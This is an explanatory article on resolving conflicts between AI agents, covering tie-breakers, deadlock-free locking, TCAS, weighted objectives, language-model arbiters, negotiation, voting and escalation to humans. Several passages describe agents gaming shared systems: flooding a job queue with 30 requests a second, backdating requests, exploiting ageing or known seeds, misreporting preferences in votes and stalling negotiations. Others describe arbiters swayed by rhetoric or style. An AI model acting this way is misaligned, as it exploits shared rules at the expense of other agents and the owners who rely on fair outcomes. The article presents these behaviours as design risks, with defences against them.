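Each round leaves the agents tied half the time, so the chance that they are still tied after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

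With more agents, each should claim less often. If 30 agents each claim with probability 1/30, exactly one claims in about 37% of rounds, so breaking the tie takes 2.7 rounds on average. If each claimed with probability 1/2, it would take about 36 million rounds.

Agents can also divide several items by choosing at random, but they are still likely to pick the same item at some point. Yuan and colleagues calculate that if two agents choose independently from eight balls, using the same probabilities, they pick different balls at most seven-eighths of the time. Their chance of collecting all eight in four steps, which requires them never to pick the same ball, is at most 27%.

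If agents break a tie by drawing random numbers, the draws have to be independent. Two copies of a program that start from the same random seed (the number from which a program generates its random numbers) will draw the same values and stay tied. Independent draws can also tie any number of times, so the system needs a limit on the number of rounds and a fixed rule to apply after that.

### Common rules and their weaknesses

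The simplest fixed rule is that the agent with the lowest ID number wins. It takes one step and needs no messages if every agent knows who is competing and someone other than the agents assigns the numbers. But the same agent always loses. If the shop is number 1 and the support site is number 2, the support site slows down every time both are busy.

Giving a resource to whichever agent asks first rewards speed. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A first-come rule also requires the system to record arrival times itself, because agents' clocks can disagree and an agent could backdate its request.

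Under rotation, agents take turns winning ties. They need a shared record of whose turn it is, or they may name different winners. Passing the turn after each tie is also safer than passing it at fixed times. If the turn changes every hour, an agent that needs extra machines only at noon and 2 pm may have a rival who holds the turn at both times.

Ageing raises a claim's priority the longer it waits, so a steady supply of new claims can't keep an old one waiting forever. However, an agent can exploit this by claiming machines long before it needs them.

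A random draw gives everyone an equal chance. If the system records the seed, anyone can repeat the draw with the same list of agents and check the result. An agent can still lose repeatedly. When two agents keep tying, each has a 1 in 32 chance of losing the next five ties. The system should also choose the seed after the claims are in. Otherwise, an agent that knows the seed can work out which draws it would win and time its claims to match.

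Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, compared several of these rules on a grid where two agents can't occupy the same square. In one test, six agents had 24 steps to get through a doorway and reach their goals:

| Rule when several agents want one square | Agents at their goal at the end | Agents blocked at least eight times in a row |
|---|---|---|
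| Reject them all | 31.25% | 68.75% |
| Process moves one at a time, in list order | 89.58% | 4.17% |
| Fixed identifier | 91.67% | 7.64% |
| Random tickets | 90.28% | 6.94% |
| Rotation | 88.89% | 8.33% |

Rejecting everyone treats the agents equally but picks no winner, so the agents try again and collide again. In another test, four agents had to visit the same square and return home. None finished under the reject-everyone rule, while all four finished under the other rules.

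Processing moves one at a time does well in the table but fails the second requirement, because the result depends on the order of the list. For example, a line of agents can all step forward if the system starts with the one at the front, but if it starts at the back, most of them are blocked because the next square is still occupied. Chen and colleagues tried all 720 orders of six agents' moves in eight situations under each of the five rules, for 28,800 trials. One-at-a-time processing produced up to six outcomes from the same moves. The other four rules, which consider all the moves together, produced one outcome per situation as long as the identifiers, tickets or turns stayed the same.

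These agents followed a simple script. Chen and colleagues also replayed moves from earlier runs with language-model agents. No two of those agents had competed for the same square, so all five rules gave identical results.

### Wait-die and wound-wait

Picking a winner for each resource separately isn't enough if agents need several resources at once. *DPBench* gave a contested fork to the lowest-numbered agent, but the agents still deadlocked. Suppose an upgrade agent and a backup agent in the cluster each need exclusive control of both the web servers and the database. If the upgrade agent locks the web servers and the backup agent locks the database, each waits for the other and neither can continue, even though there was never a tie over either resource.

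Databases face this problem constantly, because many transactions compete for the same locks. Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis (1978), in *System Level Concurrency Control for Distributed Database Systems*, introduced two solutions. Both give every transaction a timestamp when it starts and favour the older one, but they differ in who waits:

| | An older transaction wants a lock that a younger one holds | A younger transaction wants a lock that an older one holds |
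|---|---|---|
| Wait-die | The older one waits | The younger one aborts and starts again ("dies") |
| Wound-wait | The older one forces the younger one to abort ("wounds" it) | The younger one waits |

Suppose the upgrade started at 9:00 and the backup at 9:01. Under wait-die, the upgrade waits for the database. When the backup asks for the web servers, it aborts and releases the database, so the upgrade can go ahead. Under wound-wait, the backup aborts as soon as the upgrade asks for the database.

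Neither method can produce a deadlock, which requires a circle of transactions that each wait for the next. Under wait-die, a transaction waits only for younger ones, so each transaction in the circle would be younger than the one before, and the first would be younger than itself, which is impossible. The same argument works for wound-wait with "older" in place of "younger". Both arguments assume that a transaction's timestamp stays the same while others are waiting for it. If timestamps could change, a wait that was allowed when it began could later become part of a circle.

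A transaction also has to keep its timestamp when it restarts, or it could starve, meaning that it keeps losing and never finishes. Under both rules in the University of Washington slide *Two TS Schemes*, an aborted transaction restarts "with its same TS". If the backup received a new timestamp each time, it would always be among the youngest and could lose to new rivals forever. Keeping 9:01 makes it older than every transaction that starts later. Once the older ones have finished, the backup is the oldest, and neither method aborts the oldest transaction. Under wait-die, a transaction may still die several times before it gets the data it needs, as Silberschatz, Korth and Sudarshan point out in their textbook slides.

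The Linux kernel document *Wound/Wait Deadlock-Proof Mutex Design* describes both wait-die and wound-wait. Its original design, for graphics memory, took timestamps from a global counter, so no two were equal. According to the documentation, wound-wait generally causes fewer aborts than wait-die, but recovering from each one takes more work. Wound-wait suits systems with few competing transactions. Google Cloud uses it in Spanner, its distributed database.

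Both methods have practical limits for AI agents. An agent that has to abort may already have done something it can't roll back. Both methods also assume that the oldest transaction eventually finishes, but an agent stuck in a loop would keep its locks and its seniority. The system therefore also needs a time limit.

### Aircraft on a collision course

Airliners use a tie-breaker based on addresses. Since 1994, the US Federal Aviation Administration has required civilian turbine-engined aircraft with more than 30 passengers to carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS II. When two aircraft get too close, each aircraft's system tells its pilots to climb or descend, and the two instructions must be opposite.

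An FAA booklet on the aviation safety site SKYbrary explains how the systems coordinate:

1. The first system to identify the other aircraft as a threat chooses a direction, usually the one that gives the greatest vertical separation.
2. It sends the other aircraft a message that restricts it to the opposite direction, and repeats the message every second.
3. The second system normally complies.
4. If both systems identify the threat simultaneously and choose the same direction, the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice. The address is the one its transponder uses to identify it.

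The aircraft with the lower address also has priority if the situation changes later. Its system can reverse its instruction, and the other aircraft's system then has to reverse too. Only one such reversal is allowed per encounter, which prevents the two from switching back and forth.

The rule for avoiding aircraft collisions combines first come, first served with priority for the lowest identifier, but the usual objections to these methods hardly apply. Neither aircraft gains from choosing first, because both want to avoid a collision. Always giving way to lower identifiers is a minor disadvantage when it means descending instead of climbing. A more elaborate rule would also take too long, since the system typically issues its instructions 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest.

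A tie-breaker works only if the agents obey it. After an earlier version of TCAS entered service, its developers found that it handled encounters poorly when both aircraft were climbing or both descending and only one pilot followed instructions. Version 7.1 added logic to recognise this situation and reverse the instructions.

### Using the stakes to choose a winner

An arbitrary tie-breaker can miss a better outcome when two agents have equal priority but one would lose more by giving way. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) studies robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid as quickly as possible. Each robot ranked the goals and shared its ranking once. If two robots then wanted the same goal, the baseline rule gave it to the lower-numbered robot.

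In the paper's example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. Under the baseline, robot 1 takes G, and the team finishes after 8 steps, when robot 2 reaches H. If robot 2 takes G instead, the team finishes in 5 steps.

The researchers replaced the baseline with a vote. Each robot in a conflict asked its own copy of a language model who should have the goal. The copies saw the same distances and payoffs, and knew that the others were identical models deciding independently. If they disagreed, the robots waited one step and asked again with the candidates in reverse order. If they still disagreed, a seeded random draw decided. The researchers ran seven models 500 times each, on 100 maps with two to six robots. These four cover the range of results:

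| Model | Agreement on the first vote | Conflicts settled by random draw | Average steps with lowest number | Average steps with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.3% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 16.3% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible average was 13.17 steps. Voting beat the lowest-number rule on average for all seven models, and the number of runs that failed to finish within 100 steps fell from 37 to 9.

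A tie-breaker wouldn't need a language model here. The prompts contained the distances and the payoff of each possible agreement, so a short program could pick the better assignment and use the lowest number only when two were equally good. Copies of the program would agree every time. The results support looking for a relevant difference before falling back on an arbitrary one. The difference also has to come from a source the agents can't manipulate. Here it came from a shared map, but robots with competing interests could exaggerate their distances if they reported them themselves.

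### Keeping both claims

Some ties don't have to be broken immediately. Suppose two agents share a memory, and one records that each machine handles 10 requests a second while the other records 8. Many systems keep whichever value arrived last, which can replace a correct value with a wrong one.

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a program that scores each claim and keeps both if the scores are too close. With the default weights, the score is

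Ψ = (R + C + T) / 3,

where R is recency, C is the strength of the evidence and T is the agent's record of accuracy in that subject. R starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours by default. C depends on the type of evidence, up to 0.90 for a database record but only 0.30 for a bare claim. T is 0.5 for an agent with no record. The program stores an agent's own statement of confidence but ignores it in the score, so an agent gains nothing by sounding certain.

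If the scores differ by at least 0.05, the higher one wins. Suppose the figure of 10 comes from a database record and is a day old, while the figure of 8 is new but has no evidence behind it. Neither agent has a track record. The first claim scores (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.63 and the second scores (1 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.60. The difference is about 0.03, so the program keeps 10 and stores 8 as a pending alternative. If the second agent had measured its figure with a verified tool (C = 0.85), its claim would score 0.78 and 8 would replace 10.

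Jlassi and colleagues compared their program with a rule that keeps the last value. On a synthetic test of shared memory, the share of decisions that chose a wrong value when the right one was available was 12.7% with the program and 23.3% with the rule. On a set of questions with conflicting web sources, the shares were 3.9% and 12.2%. But the program decided far fewer cases than the rule, 58% compared with 97% on the first test and 21% compared with 89% on the second. If undecided cases count as errors, the rule was more accurate on both tests.

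Keeping both claims is a deliberate choice to give up the first requirement. That can make sense for a disputed fact, which the system can mark as uncertain or send to a person, but the shop and the support site can't both have the same 10 machines. Even for facts, the older claim stays active until the dispute is settled, so an agent that ignores the pending alternative will act as if the older claim had won.

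The program also fails the second requirement when agents write at the same time. Replaying the same claims one after another always gave the same result. When the researchers submitted them concurrently, the result matched in 30% of runs on one workload and in none on two others. No claims were lost, but which one was active depended on timing. Jlassi and colleagues say this needs fixing before several agents write to the memory at once. One option is to number the claims as they arrive and process them in that order. Each run would then be repeatable from its log, though an agent could still benefit from submitting its claim first.

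## Arbiters, weighted objectives and negotiation

At 700 requests a second, a priority rule sets the cluster to either 70 machines or 60. The company may prefer a number in between, or one that depends on how much each side stands to lose. It then needs a method that considers the particular case, such as a formula that adds up the losses, an arbiter that weighs both claims, or a negotiation or vote among the agents.

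### Weighted objectives

With weighted objectives, each agent submits a penalty function that scores how bad each possible outcome is for its goal. Each goal has a weight, and a program picks the outcome with the lowest weighted total penalty.

In the cluster, the penalties could be the squared distances from the numbers that the agents ask for. The program would then minimise

a(70 − m)² + b(m − 60)²,

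where m is the number of machines, a is the weight of the latency goal and b is the weight of the cost goal. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means that a(70 − m) = b(m − 60), so

m = (70a + 60b) / (a + b).

If a = 3 and b = 1, m is 67.5. The cluster can't run half a machine, and 67 and 68 machines both give a total of 76, so the program still needs a tie-breaker.

The answer lies between the two requests because squaring penalises large misses disproportionately. With linear penalties, the program minimises a(70 − m) + b(m − 60), and each additional machine between 60 and 70 changes the total by b − a. The program therefore chooses 70 if a is larger and 60 if b is larger. Weights of 3 and 1 give the same answer as weights of 1.01 and 1, so the weights act as a priority rule.

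A compromise of 67 machines exceeds the cap and still leaves 30 requests a second waiting, so it fails both goals as their owners wrote them. Weighting makes sense only if the owners care by how much a goal is missed. If the company can't pay for more than 60 machines, the cap should be a limit on the search instead of a term in the formula, and the program will return 60. Without such a limit, the overspend grows with demand. At 7,000 requests a second, the same weights give 540 machines, nine times the cap.

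Weighted totals can also miss a good compromise. Suppose the company has three configurations to choose from, with penalties between 0 and 1:

| Configuration | Latency penalty | Cost penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 1 |
| Cheap | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If latency has weight w, cost has weight 1 − w and lower scores are better, the fast configuration scores 1 − w, the cheap one scores w and the mixed one scores 0.6 whatever the weights. Either the fast or the cheap configuration always scores 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the mixed one, even if both owners would be happy with it.

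### Who sets the weights, and on what scale

The cluster formula is simple because both penalties are measured in machines, but usually the units differ. If one agent measures delay in milliseconds and the other measures cost in euros, switching from milliseconds to seconds divides the squared delay penalty by a million. Delay would then have almost no effect on the program's choice unless someone also changed the weight. Janz and colleagues say that finding a common scale is one of the hard parts of this method, and warn that the formula can build in operational choices without making them explicit.

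One remedy is to rescale each penalty so that 0 is the best possible outcome and 1 the worst. The result then depends on which outcomes are included. Adding an option with a very high penalty on one goal shrinks the other options' rescaled penalties on that goal, which can change the choice between them.

Another remedy is to express all the goals in money. For their network-slice example, Janz and colleagues propose weighting each slice by its revenue and by the penalties the operator would owe for poor service. This works where a contract sets a penalty for the failure, but few contracts set one for a delayed emergency call.

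A third option is to multiply the gains instead of adding the penalties. If the latency agent's gain is m − 60 and the cost agent's is 70 − m, the product (m − 60)(70 − m) is highest at 65. Changing the units of one gain multiplies every product by the same number, so the best choice stays the same. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses a product of this kind to score bargains between language-model agents. Multiplying gains requires a starting point for measuring each one, normally what each side gets without a deal, and the owners may disagree about that too.

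The agents shouldn't set the weights themselves. If the latency agent could raise its own weight from 3 to 30, it would get 69.7 machines instead of 67.5. The weights should come from someone with authority over both goals, who may find it easier to judge concrete cases than abstract numbers. If that person says that 68 machines would be right at 700 requests a second, then

a/b = (68 − 60) / (70 − 68) = 4.

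A second question to the manager can test the formula. With a/b = 4, it gives 76 machines at 800 requests a second. If the manager thinks 76 is far too many, the formula doesn't describe what the company wants, and the company may need a firm upper limit on the number of machines.

A program can decide whether to intervene at all in a similar way. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) compares the expected loss from leaving a conflict alone with the cost of intervening and the loss that would remain. If intervention is worthwhile, the program picks one of six mechanisms. Three cancel, weaken or replace an application's action, and the other three calculate a compromise from the applications' utilities.

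### Language-model arbiters

A formula needs numbers, and there may be no penalty function for a goal like "keep the site pleasant to use". A language-model arbiter can work from ordinary sentences. Its designer chooses what goes in the prompt, usually the two claims, some facts about the system and the owners' instructions, and the model returns a decision with reasons.

An arbiter's decision should depend on the merits of the claims, not on which agent argues better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models judge this way, using 15 legal cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Twenty judge configurations then read the facts, the central legal question and two opposing arguments from different models, and named the winner. The writers were assigned to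 sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would have picked each writer about half the time. The stronger writer won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest writer faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Swapping the order of the arguments also changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1 and 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 nano was the judge least influenced by the quality of the arguments, apparently because it couldn't tell strong ones from weak ones, so being hard to persuade doesn't necessarily make a model a good arbiter.

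Newer models judge more consistently. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had five models from 2026 choose the better of two answers. On a set of varied user questions, the models repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts when asked again. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond those that changed by chance, compared with 21 and 37 for two older models.

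Style still influenced the models. When they had to pick the clearer of two correct answers, they were right 94% to 98% of the time. After the researchers padded an answer or rewrote it in an emotional tone, accuracy fell to between 77% and 84%. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

Arbitration may be harder than these averages suggest, because many conflicts that reach an arbiter are close calls. The same study tested models that return a probability for each option instead of text. In most of the tests, irrelevant cues changed 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

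A designer can reduce some of these problems by having agents submit their claims in fixed fields, such as the number of machines and the expected delay, which leaves little room for rhetoric. The system can also ask the arbiter twice, with the claims in opposite orders, and use a tie-breaker if the answers differ.

Preventing an agent from reopening a case in the same conversation also helps. In another test by Suttle and Lillis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first decided a case without any arguments. When a fresh prompt included an argument for the other side, the model reached the opposite decision in 11% of trials. When the prompt also included its earlier decision, it reversed that decision in 55%. GPT-5.1 didn't have this weakness, so the specific model in use is worth testing.

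### Deterministic arbiters and the single point of failure

A deterministic arbiter applies fixed code to recorded inputs, so an engineer can replay a decision and see why one claim won. The shared-memory program of Jlassi and colleagues, described in the previous section, is one example. It rejects any claim in which an agent tries to fill in its own authority fields. If agents keep switching an entry back and forth, the program freezes it, so an agent can't win by repeating itself. Trust that an agent earns in one subject doesn't carry over to another.

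Jlassi and colleagues kept language models out of the decision because the models are open to manipulation and their verdicts can't be replayed. But they compared their program only with simple rules and other versions of itself, so their results don't show that it decides better than a language-model arbiter. The program settles disputes about facts, and an arbiter for goals would need different scores, because strong evidence that the site needs 70 machines doesn't show that the company should pay for them.

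*The Arbitration Patterns* (Sempf, 2026) describes deterministic arbitration for permissions. Two of the patterns, priority and specificity, are the familiar priority rules. In another, both sides must approve an action, which Sempf recommends when neither has agreed to defer to the other. This is safe when doing nothing is safe, but it can also block a needed change. If the cluster has 50 machines when demand reaches 700 requests a second, and each agent approves only machine counts that meet its own goal, no change can pass and 200 requests a second have to wait. In the last pattern, the arbiter halts if it can't confirm the current state of the system.

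Either kind of arbiter is a single point of failure. When every conflict goes through one program, they all go unresolved if it stops, and an attacker who can influence it can influence every decision. Janz and colleagues warn that this risk applies to any method that relies on utilities, offers or arguments from the agents. They recommend recording where each input came from, checking that the agents have permission for the resulting action, and keeping a record that people can audit.

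A deterministic arbiter is easier to back up, because a second copy that receives the same inputs in the same order gives the same answer. Two copies of a language model may disagree, so the backup can be a simpler method, such as the scoring formula in the smart home of Rangila and colleagues. A later section covers experiments with teams of language-model agents in which one agent is both leader and arbiter.

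### Negotiation and PERSUADER

In a negotiation, the agents exchange offers until they find one they all accept. *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation* (Sycara, 1988) presents PERSUADER, an early program that mediated labour disputes between a company and its union. The two sides' goals conflicted on matters such as wages and pensions, and the program had to work without exact information about how much each side valued them.

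PERSUADER used earlier disputes as a guide to possible settlements. It also estimated how each side would trade one issue against another. A union might, for example, accept a smaller pay rise in return for a better pension. *Utility Theory in Conflict Resolution* (Sycara, 1988) describes using these estimates to generate a compromise, to check whether a new proposal improves on a rejected one, and to predict how well an argument will work.

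The program negotiated with each side separately. If the two sides deadlocked, it could restructure the problem (Sycara, 1991, *Problem Restructuring in Negotiation*) or use arguments to change how much a side valued an issue.

Persuasion of that kind is risky when AI agents negotiate for their owners. If the cost agent convinces the latency agent that fast pages matter less, they may agree to something the website's manager would reject. Each agent therefore needs a mandate, such as "accept no fewer than 66 machines", and a program should check the final deal against it. Mandates can be incompatible, in which case negotiation cannot produce a deal.

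### A power-grid experiment

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compared direct negotiation, mediation and a fixed procedure on a simulated power grid. A cost agent and a resilience agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, shared control of two diesel generators and two batteries. The researchers chose an hour when electricity was expensive. The cost agent's best plan was to run the generators at 0.6 megawatts in total and discharge the batteries at 0.3375 megawatts. The resilience agent's best plan was to keep the generators off to save fuel and charge the batteries at 0.3375 megawatts.

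The agents submitted settings for each device, with a short public message, but kept their objective functions private. Each had a tool to find its own best settings and another to calculate a counteroffer for a chosen degree of flexibility. The three methods worked as follows:

- In direct negotiation, the agents exchanged offers with each other.
- In mediation, a third agent collected the offers and proposed compromises, giving more weight to agents that had moved towards its earlier proposals.
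- In the fixed procedure, a program calculated the compromise as a weighted average of the offers. If the agents hadn't agreed after ten rounds, its last average became the decision.

The program started with equal weights. After that, each agent's weight was

distance from its first offer to the last compromise / distance from its current offer to the last compromise.

An agent that moves closer therefore gains influence. With only one quantity to settle, though, this has no effect. In the cluster, the first compromise between 70 and 60 is 65. If the latency agent then drops to 68 and the cost agent stays at 60, their weights are 5/3 and 1, and the new average is

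(5/3 × 68 + 60) / (5/3 + 1) = 65.

The latency agent's greater weight exactly offsets its smaller request. The grid agents had to agree on several devices, so each could concede what mattered less to it. The cost agent gave up diesel to get some power from the batteries.

The researchers ran each method 20 times. They scored the results for each agent from 0, its worst possible outcome, to 1, its best:

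| Method | Average score, cost agent | Average score, resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first offers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three beat the midpoint for both agents, though mediation barely did so for the cost agent. Poudel and colleagues also compared the methods on Pareto efficiency (neither agent could do better without the other doing worse), consistency (repeated runs give similar results) and fairness (the two agents make similar sacrifices). Direct negotiation was the most efficient, but its results varied widely and were less fair. Methods with more structure gave fairer and more consistent results but were less efficient.

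The gap between the two agents' average scores was 0.12 with mediation and 0.07 with direct negotiation, so the averages don't show the gain in fairness. This doesn't refute the finding, because uneven deals in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but a company that cares about fairness should look at individual deals.

In the paper's sample runs, direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The fixed procedure ran out of time because the resilience agent refused to switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. The prompt may also have encouraged concessions, because it warned the cost agent that it would not be considered in future without an agreement in ten rounds. The experiment used one hour of simulated data and one language model, so it can't show which method would work best elsewhere.

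### Agents that bargain for themselves

Agents with different owners may push harder for their own gains. Erdogan and colleagues told ten models to maximise their own gains in several kinds of trade, and varied how much each agent knew about the other. In one game, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. When both knew only which goods the other preferred, pairs of GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 97.7% of the maximum total gain. When they also knew the exact values, this fell to 90.8% because the agents made more counteroffers that increased their own share but reduced the total. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 72.1% to 85.6% with the exact values, so it is hard to give one rule for all models.

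Which agent goes first can matter even more. In one game, a buyer and a seller with full information had to agree on a price with only one offer and one reply. GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when they replied. With six messages, they took 74.5% when they went first and 32.6% when they went second. A system that lets agents negotiate should therefore allow several rounds, and it could alternate who goes first.

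The researchers also tried a mediator that proposed deals to maximise the total gain, which both agents had to accept. It came close to the maximum when it had full information, while direct negotiation in the same markets worked better when the agents knew only each other's rankings. It may therefore make sense to give exact values only to the mediator, if the owners trust it with them.

Negotiation also takes time, so, like rehearsal, it doesn't suit the fastest controllers. The system needs a default for when the agents don't reach a deal in time, and an agent that benefits from the default has a reason to stall.

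### Voting

In a vote, each agent submits a choice or a ranking, and a rule combines them into a decision. Voting is little use with two agents, because every disagreement is a tie. With more agents, it gives more weight to the number of agents behind a goal than to the goal's importance, so three latency agents can outvote one cost agent, and an owner could add copies of an agent to win. Janz and colleagues expect voting to be mainly a building block in network management, for example when several analysis programs must agree on what is happening.

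Ties can occur with any number of agents, and agents can exploit them. Suppose five agents vote on whether to run 60, 65 or 70 machines, and the lower number wins a tie. Two agents vote for 60 and two vote for 70. The fifth prefers 65, then 70, then 60. If it votes honestly, 60 and 70 tie, and the cluster runs 60 machines, the fifth agent's last choice. If it votes for 70 instead, it gets its second choice.

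This is strategic voting, and changing the rule won't eliminate it in general. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) states the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for deterministic rules that choose among three or more options. Under such a rule, if every option can win and no single voter always decides the result, there is some situation in which a voter can gain by misreporting its preferences.

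The theorem doesn't cover a choice between two options, where a majority vote gives agents no reason to lie. It also doesn't cover a fixed priority rule that always follows the top-ranked agent, but under that rule the other agents' votes don't matter.

It also assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. Agents choosing a number of machines often have simpler preferences, where each wants the result as close as possible to its own number. The system can then use the median. If three agents ask for 60, 64 and 70, the median is 64. The agent that wants 70 can't raise the result by asking for 100, and asking for less than 64 would only lower it. If the system used the average instead, asking for 100 would bring the result closer to 70.

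Even where manipulation is possible, the theorem doesn't imply that it will happen. According to *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), whether it does depends on how much voters know about one another's judgments and whether they also care about being truthful. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a test of whether language models can find false votes that would get the voter a better outcome. It covers 600 elections under five voting rules, but their paper gives only reference results and none for actual models.

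### Matching methods to conflicts

Janz and colleagues recommend choosing among these methods according to the type of conflict. They split soft contradictions into trade-offs between aims, such as speed and cost, and competition for a limited resource:

| Type of conflict | Recommended methods |
|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | A ruling by a coordinator; refusal and renegotiation; precedence |
| Trade-off between aims | Weighted utilities; negotiation; argumentation |
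| Competition for a resource | Markets; partitioning; priority queues; constraint optimisation |
| Action and ordering conflict | Detection before execution; taking turns; priority; constraint optimisation |
| Impact-level conflict | Rehearsal on a digital twin; joint analysis and decision; assessment afterwards |
| Goal against a constraint that isn't a goal | Permissions and prohibitions; argumentation; restating the constraint as a goal; precedence |

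In argumentation, the agents give reasons for and against each option, and the system models which reasons defeat which, which is useful when someone has to defend the decision later. Constraint optimisation searches for the combination of actions that breaks the fewest or least important constraints. In a market, agents bid for resources. Janz and colleagues cite research showing that a market can match an ideal central planner if the services depend on one another in a simple, tree-like way, but that this is not guaranteed when the dependencies are tangled. They also think markets are poorly suited to disputes over aims, as opposed to resources.

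Since no method handles every conflict, Janz and colleagues suggest combining them in layers. For the network slice whose expansion harms its neighbour, the layers would work like this:

1. Limits rule out unacceptable actions. Each slice has a latency target and a maximum share of radio capacity, and no agent can propose anything outside them.
2. A decision method chooses among the remaining actions. Here, the system compares plans by weighted utility, and decides on the expansion and the admission of new sessions together.
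3. A digital twin rehearses the candidates, and the system discards those that would cause harm.
4. If the chosen plan still causes trouble, the system returns to the last configuration known to work and alerts an operator.

The order is sensible because the firm limits are outside the part of the system that bargains. A persuasive agent can win a larger share for its slice, but not more than the maximum. The limits could still be wrong, and the layers may conflict with one another, which Janz and colleagues list as an open problem.

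They recommend starting with four methods for network agents: rulings by a coordinator, weighted utilities, negotiation, and permissions and prohibitions. They would add markets, voting and digital twins later. Delaying digital twins is hard to reconcile with their view that emergent conflicts dominate live operation, since digital twins are their main tool for catching such conflicts in advance.

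Janz and colleagues recommend the table and the layers but report no tests of either. Other researchers have tested some of the parts, mostly in simulation. Poudel and colleagues tested three possible decision methods for a single conflict. In the simulation by Wadud and colleagues, described earlier, intervening selectively also gave better network performance than a fixed-priority method. Almohammedi and colleagues used a digital twin to test rehearsal and a return to earlier settings. None of these experiments combined all four layers.

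## Escalation to a human or higher authority

The last step in Janz and colleagues' layered design is to alert an operator. This step needs as much planning as the automatic ones. When a cluster needs 70 machines but is allowed to run only 60, alerting someone who is asleep or has no authority over the budget does not resolve the conflict.

### A complete escalation policy

An escalation policy specifies what triggers it, who receives the case, what the message contains, what the agents do in the meantime, how long they wait, and what happens if nobody answers. For the cluster, it could look like this:

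| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Demand stays above 600 requests a second for two minutes, or the agents undo each other's changes twice while demand is steady |
| Recipient | The operations manager on duty, who may allow up to 80 machines for up to four hours; only the finance director can allow more |
| Message | Current figures, both goals, the options with their costs, and the deadline |
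| Meanwhile | The cluster runs 60 machines, and neither agent can change the number |
| Waiting time | Ten minutes, then another ten for the manager's deputy |
| No answer | The cluster stays at 60 until demand falls to 600 or below, and the owners review the case the next working day |

The manager might receive this message at 2:02 pm:

> Demand has been about 700 requests a second since 2:00 pm. Meeting the latency goal takes 70 machines, but the cost goal caps the cluster at 60, so about 100 requests a second are waiting. You can reply A to stay at 60 machines or B to run 70 until 6:00 pm for an extra $80. If you haven't replied by 2:12, this goes to your deputy.

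Option B has an end time so that a decision about one afternoon doesn't become a permanent change to the cap. When the manager answers, the system also has to check that the answer still fits the situation. If demand has reached 800 by then, 70 machines are no longer enough, and the system has to send the manager a new message.

The default also involves a tradeoff. Staying at 60 machines respects the budget but could leave the site slow all night. The owners might prefer to run 70 and discuss the bill in the morning.

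A program that monitors the cluster should trigger escalation, because language models often drop one of two conflicting instructions without mentioning it, as the *ConInstruct* tests showed. Agents should still be able to escalate a case themselves, as the agents in the next section did when they called a truce and asked for a human.

### The Überlingen collision

If agents can receive orders from two authorities, the policy also has to state which one prevails. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, describes how two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 after one crew received contradictory instructions. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on crossing courses at about 36,000 feet, under the same controller in Zurich. Both had TCAS, the collision avoidance system described in the section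 on tie-breakers.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In 2002, a Boeing and a Tupolev collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The Boeing's crew had followed an instruction to descend from TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system. The Tupolev's crew had received a TCAS instruction to climb and an order from the air traffic controller to descend. The copilot twice pointed out the instruction to climb, but the pilot in command trusted the controller, so both aircraft descended.

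The Tupolev operator's regulations prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but its manual described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Neither those regulations nor the international documents made clear what to do if TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless that would be too dangerous. TCAS should take priority over the human controller here because it gives the two aircraft complementary instructions, which no longer fit together if the controller overrides one of them.

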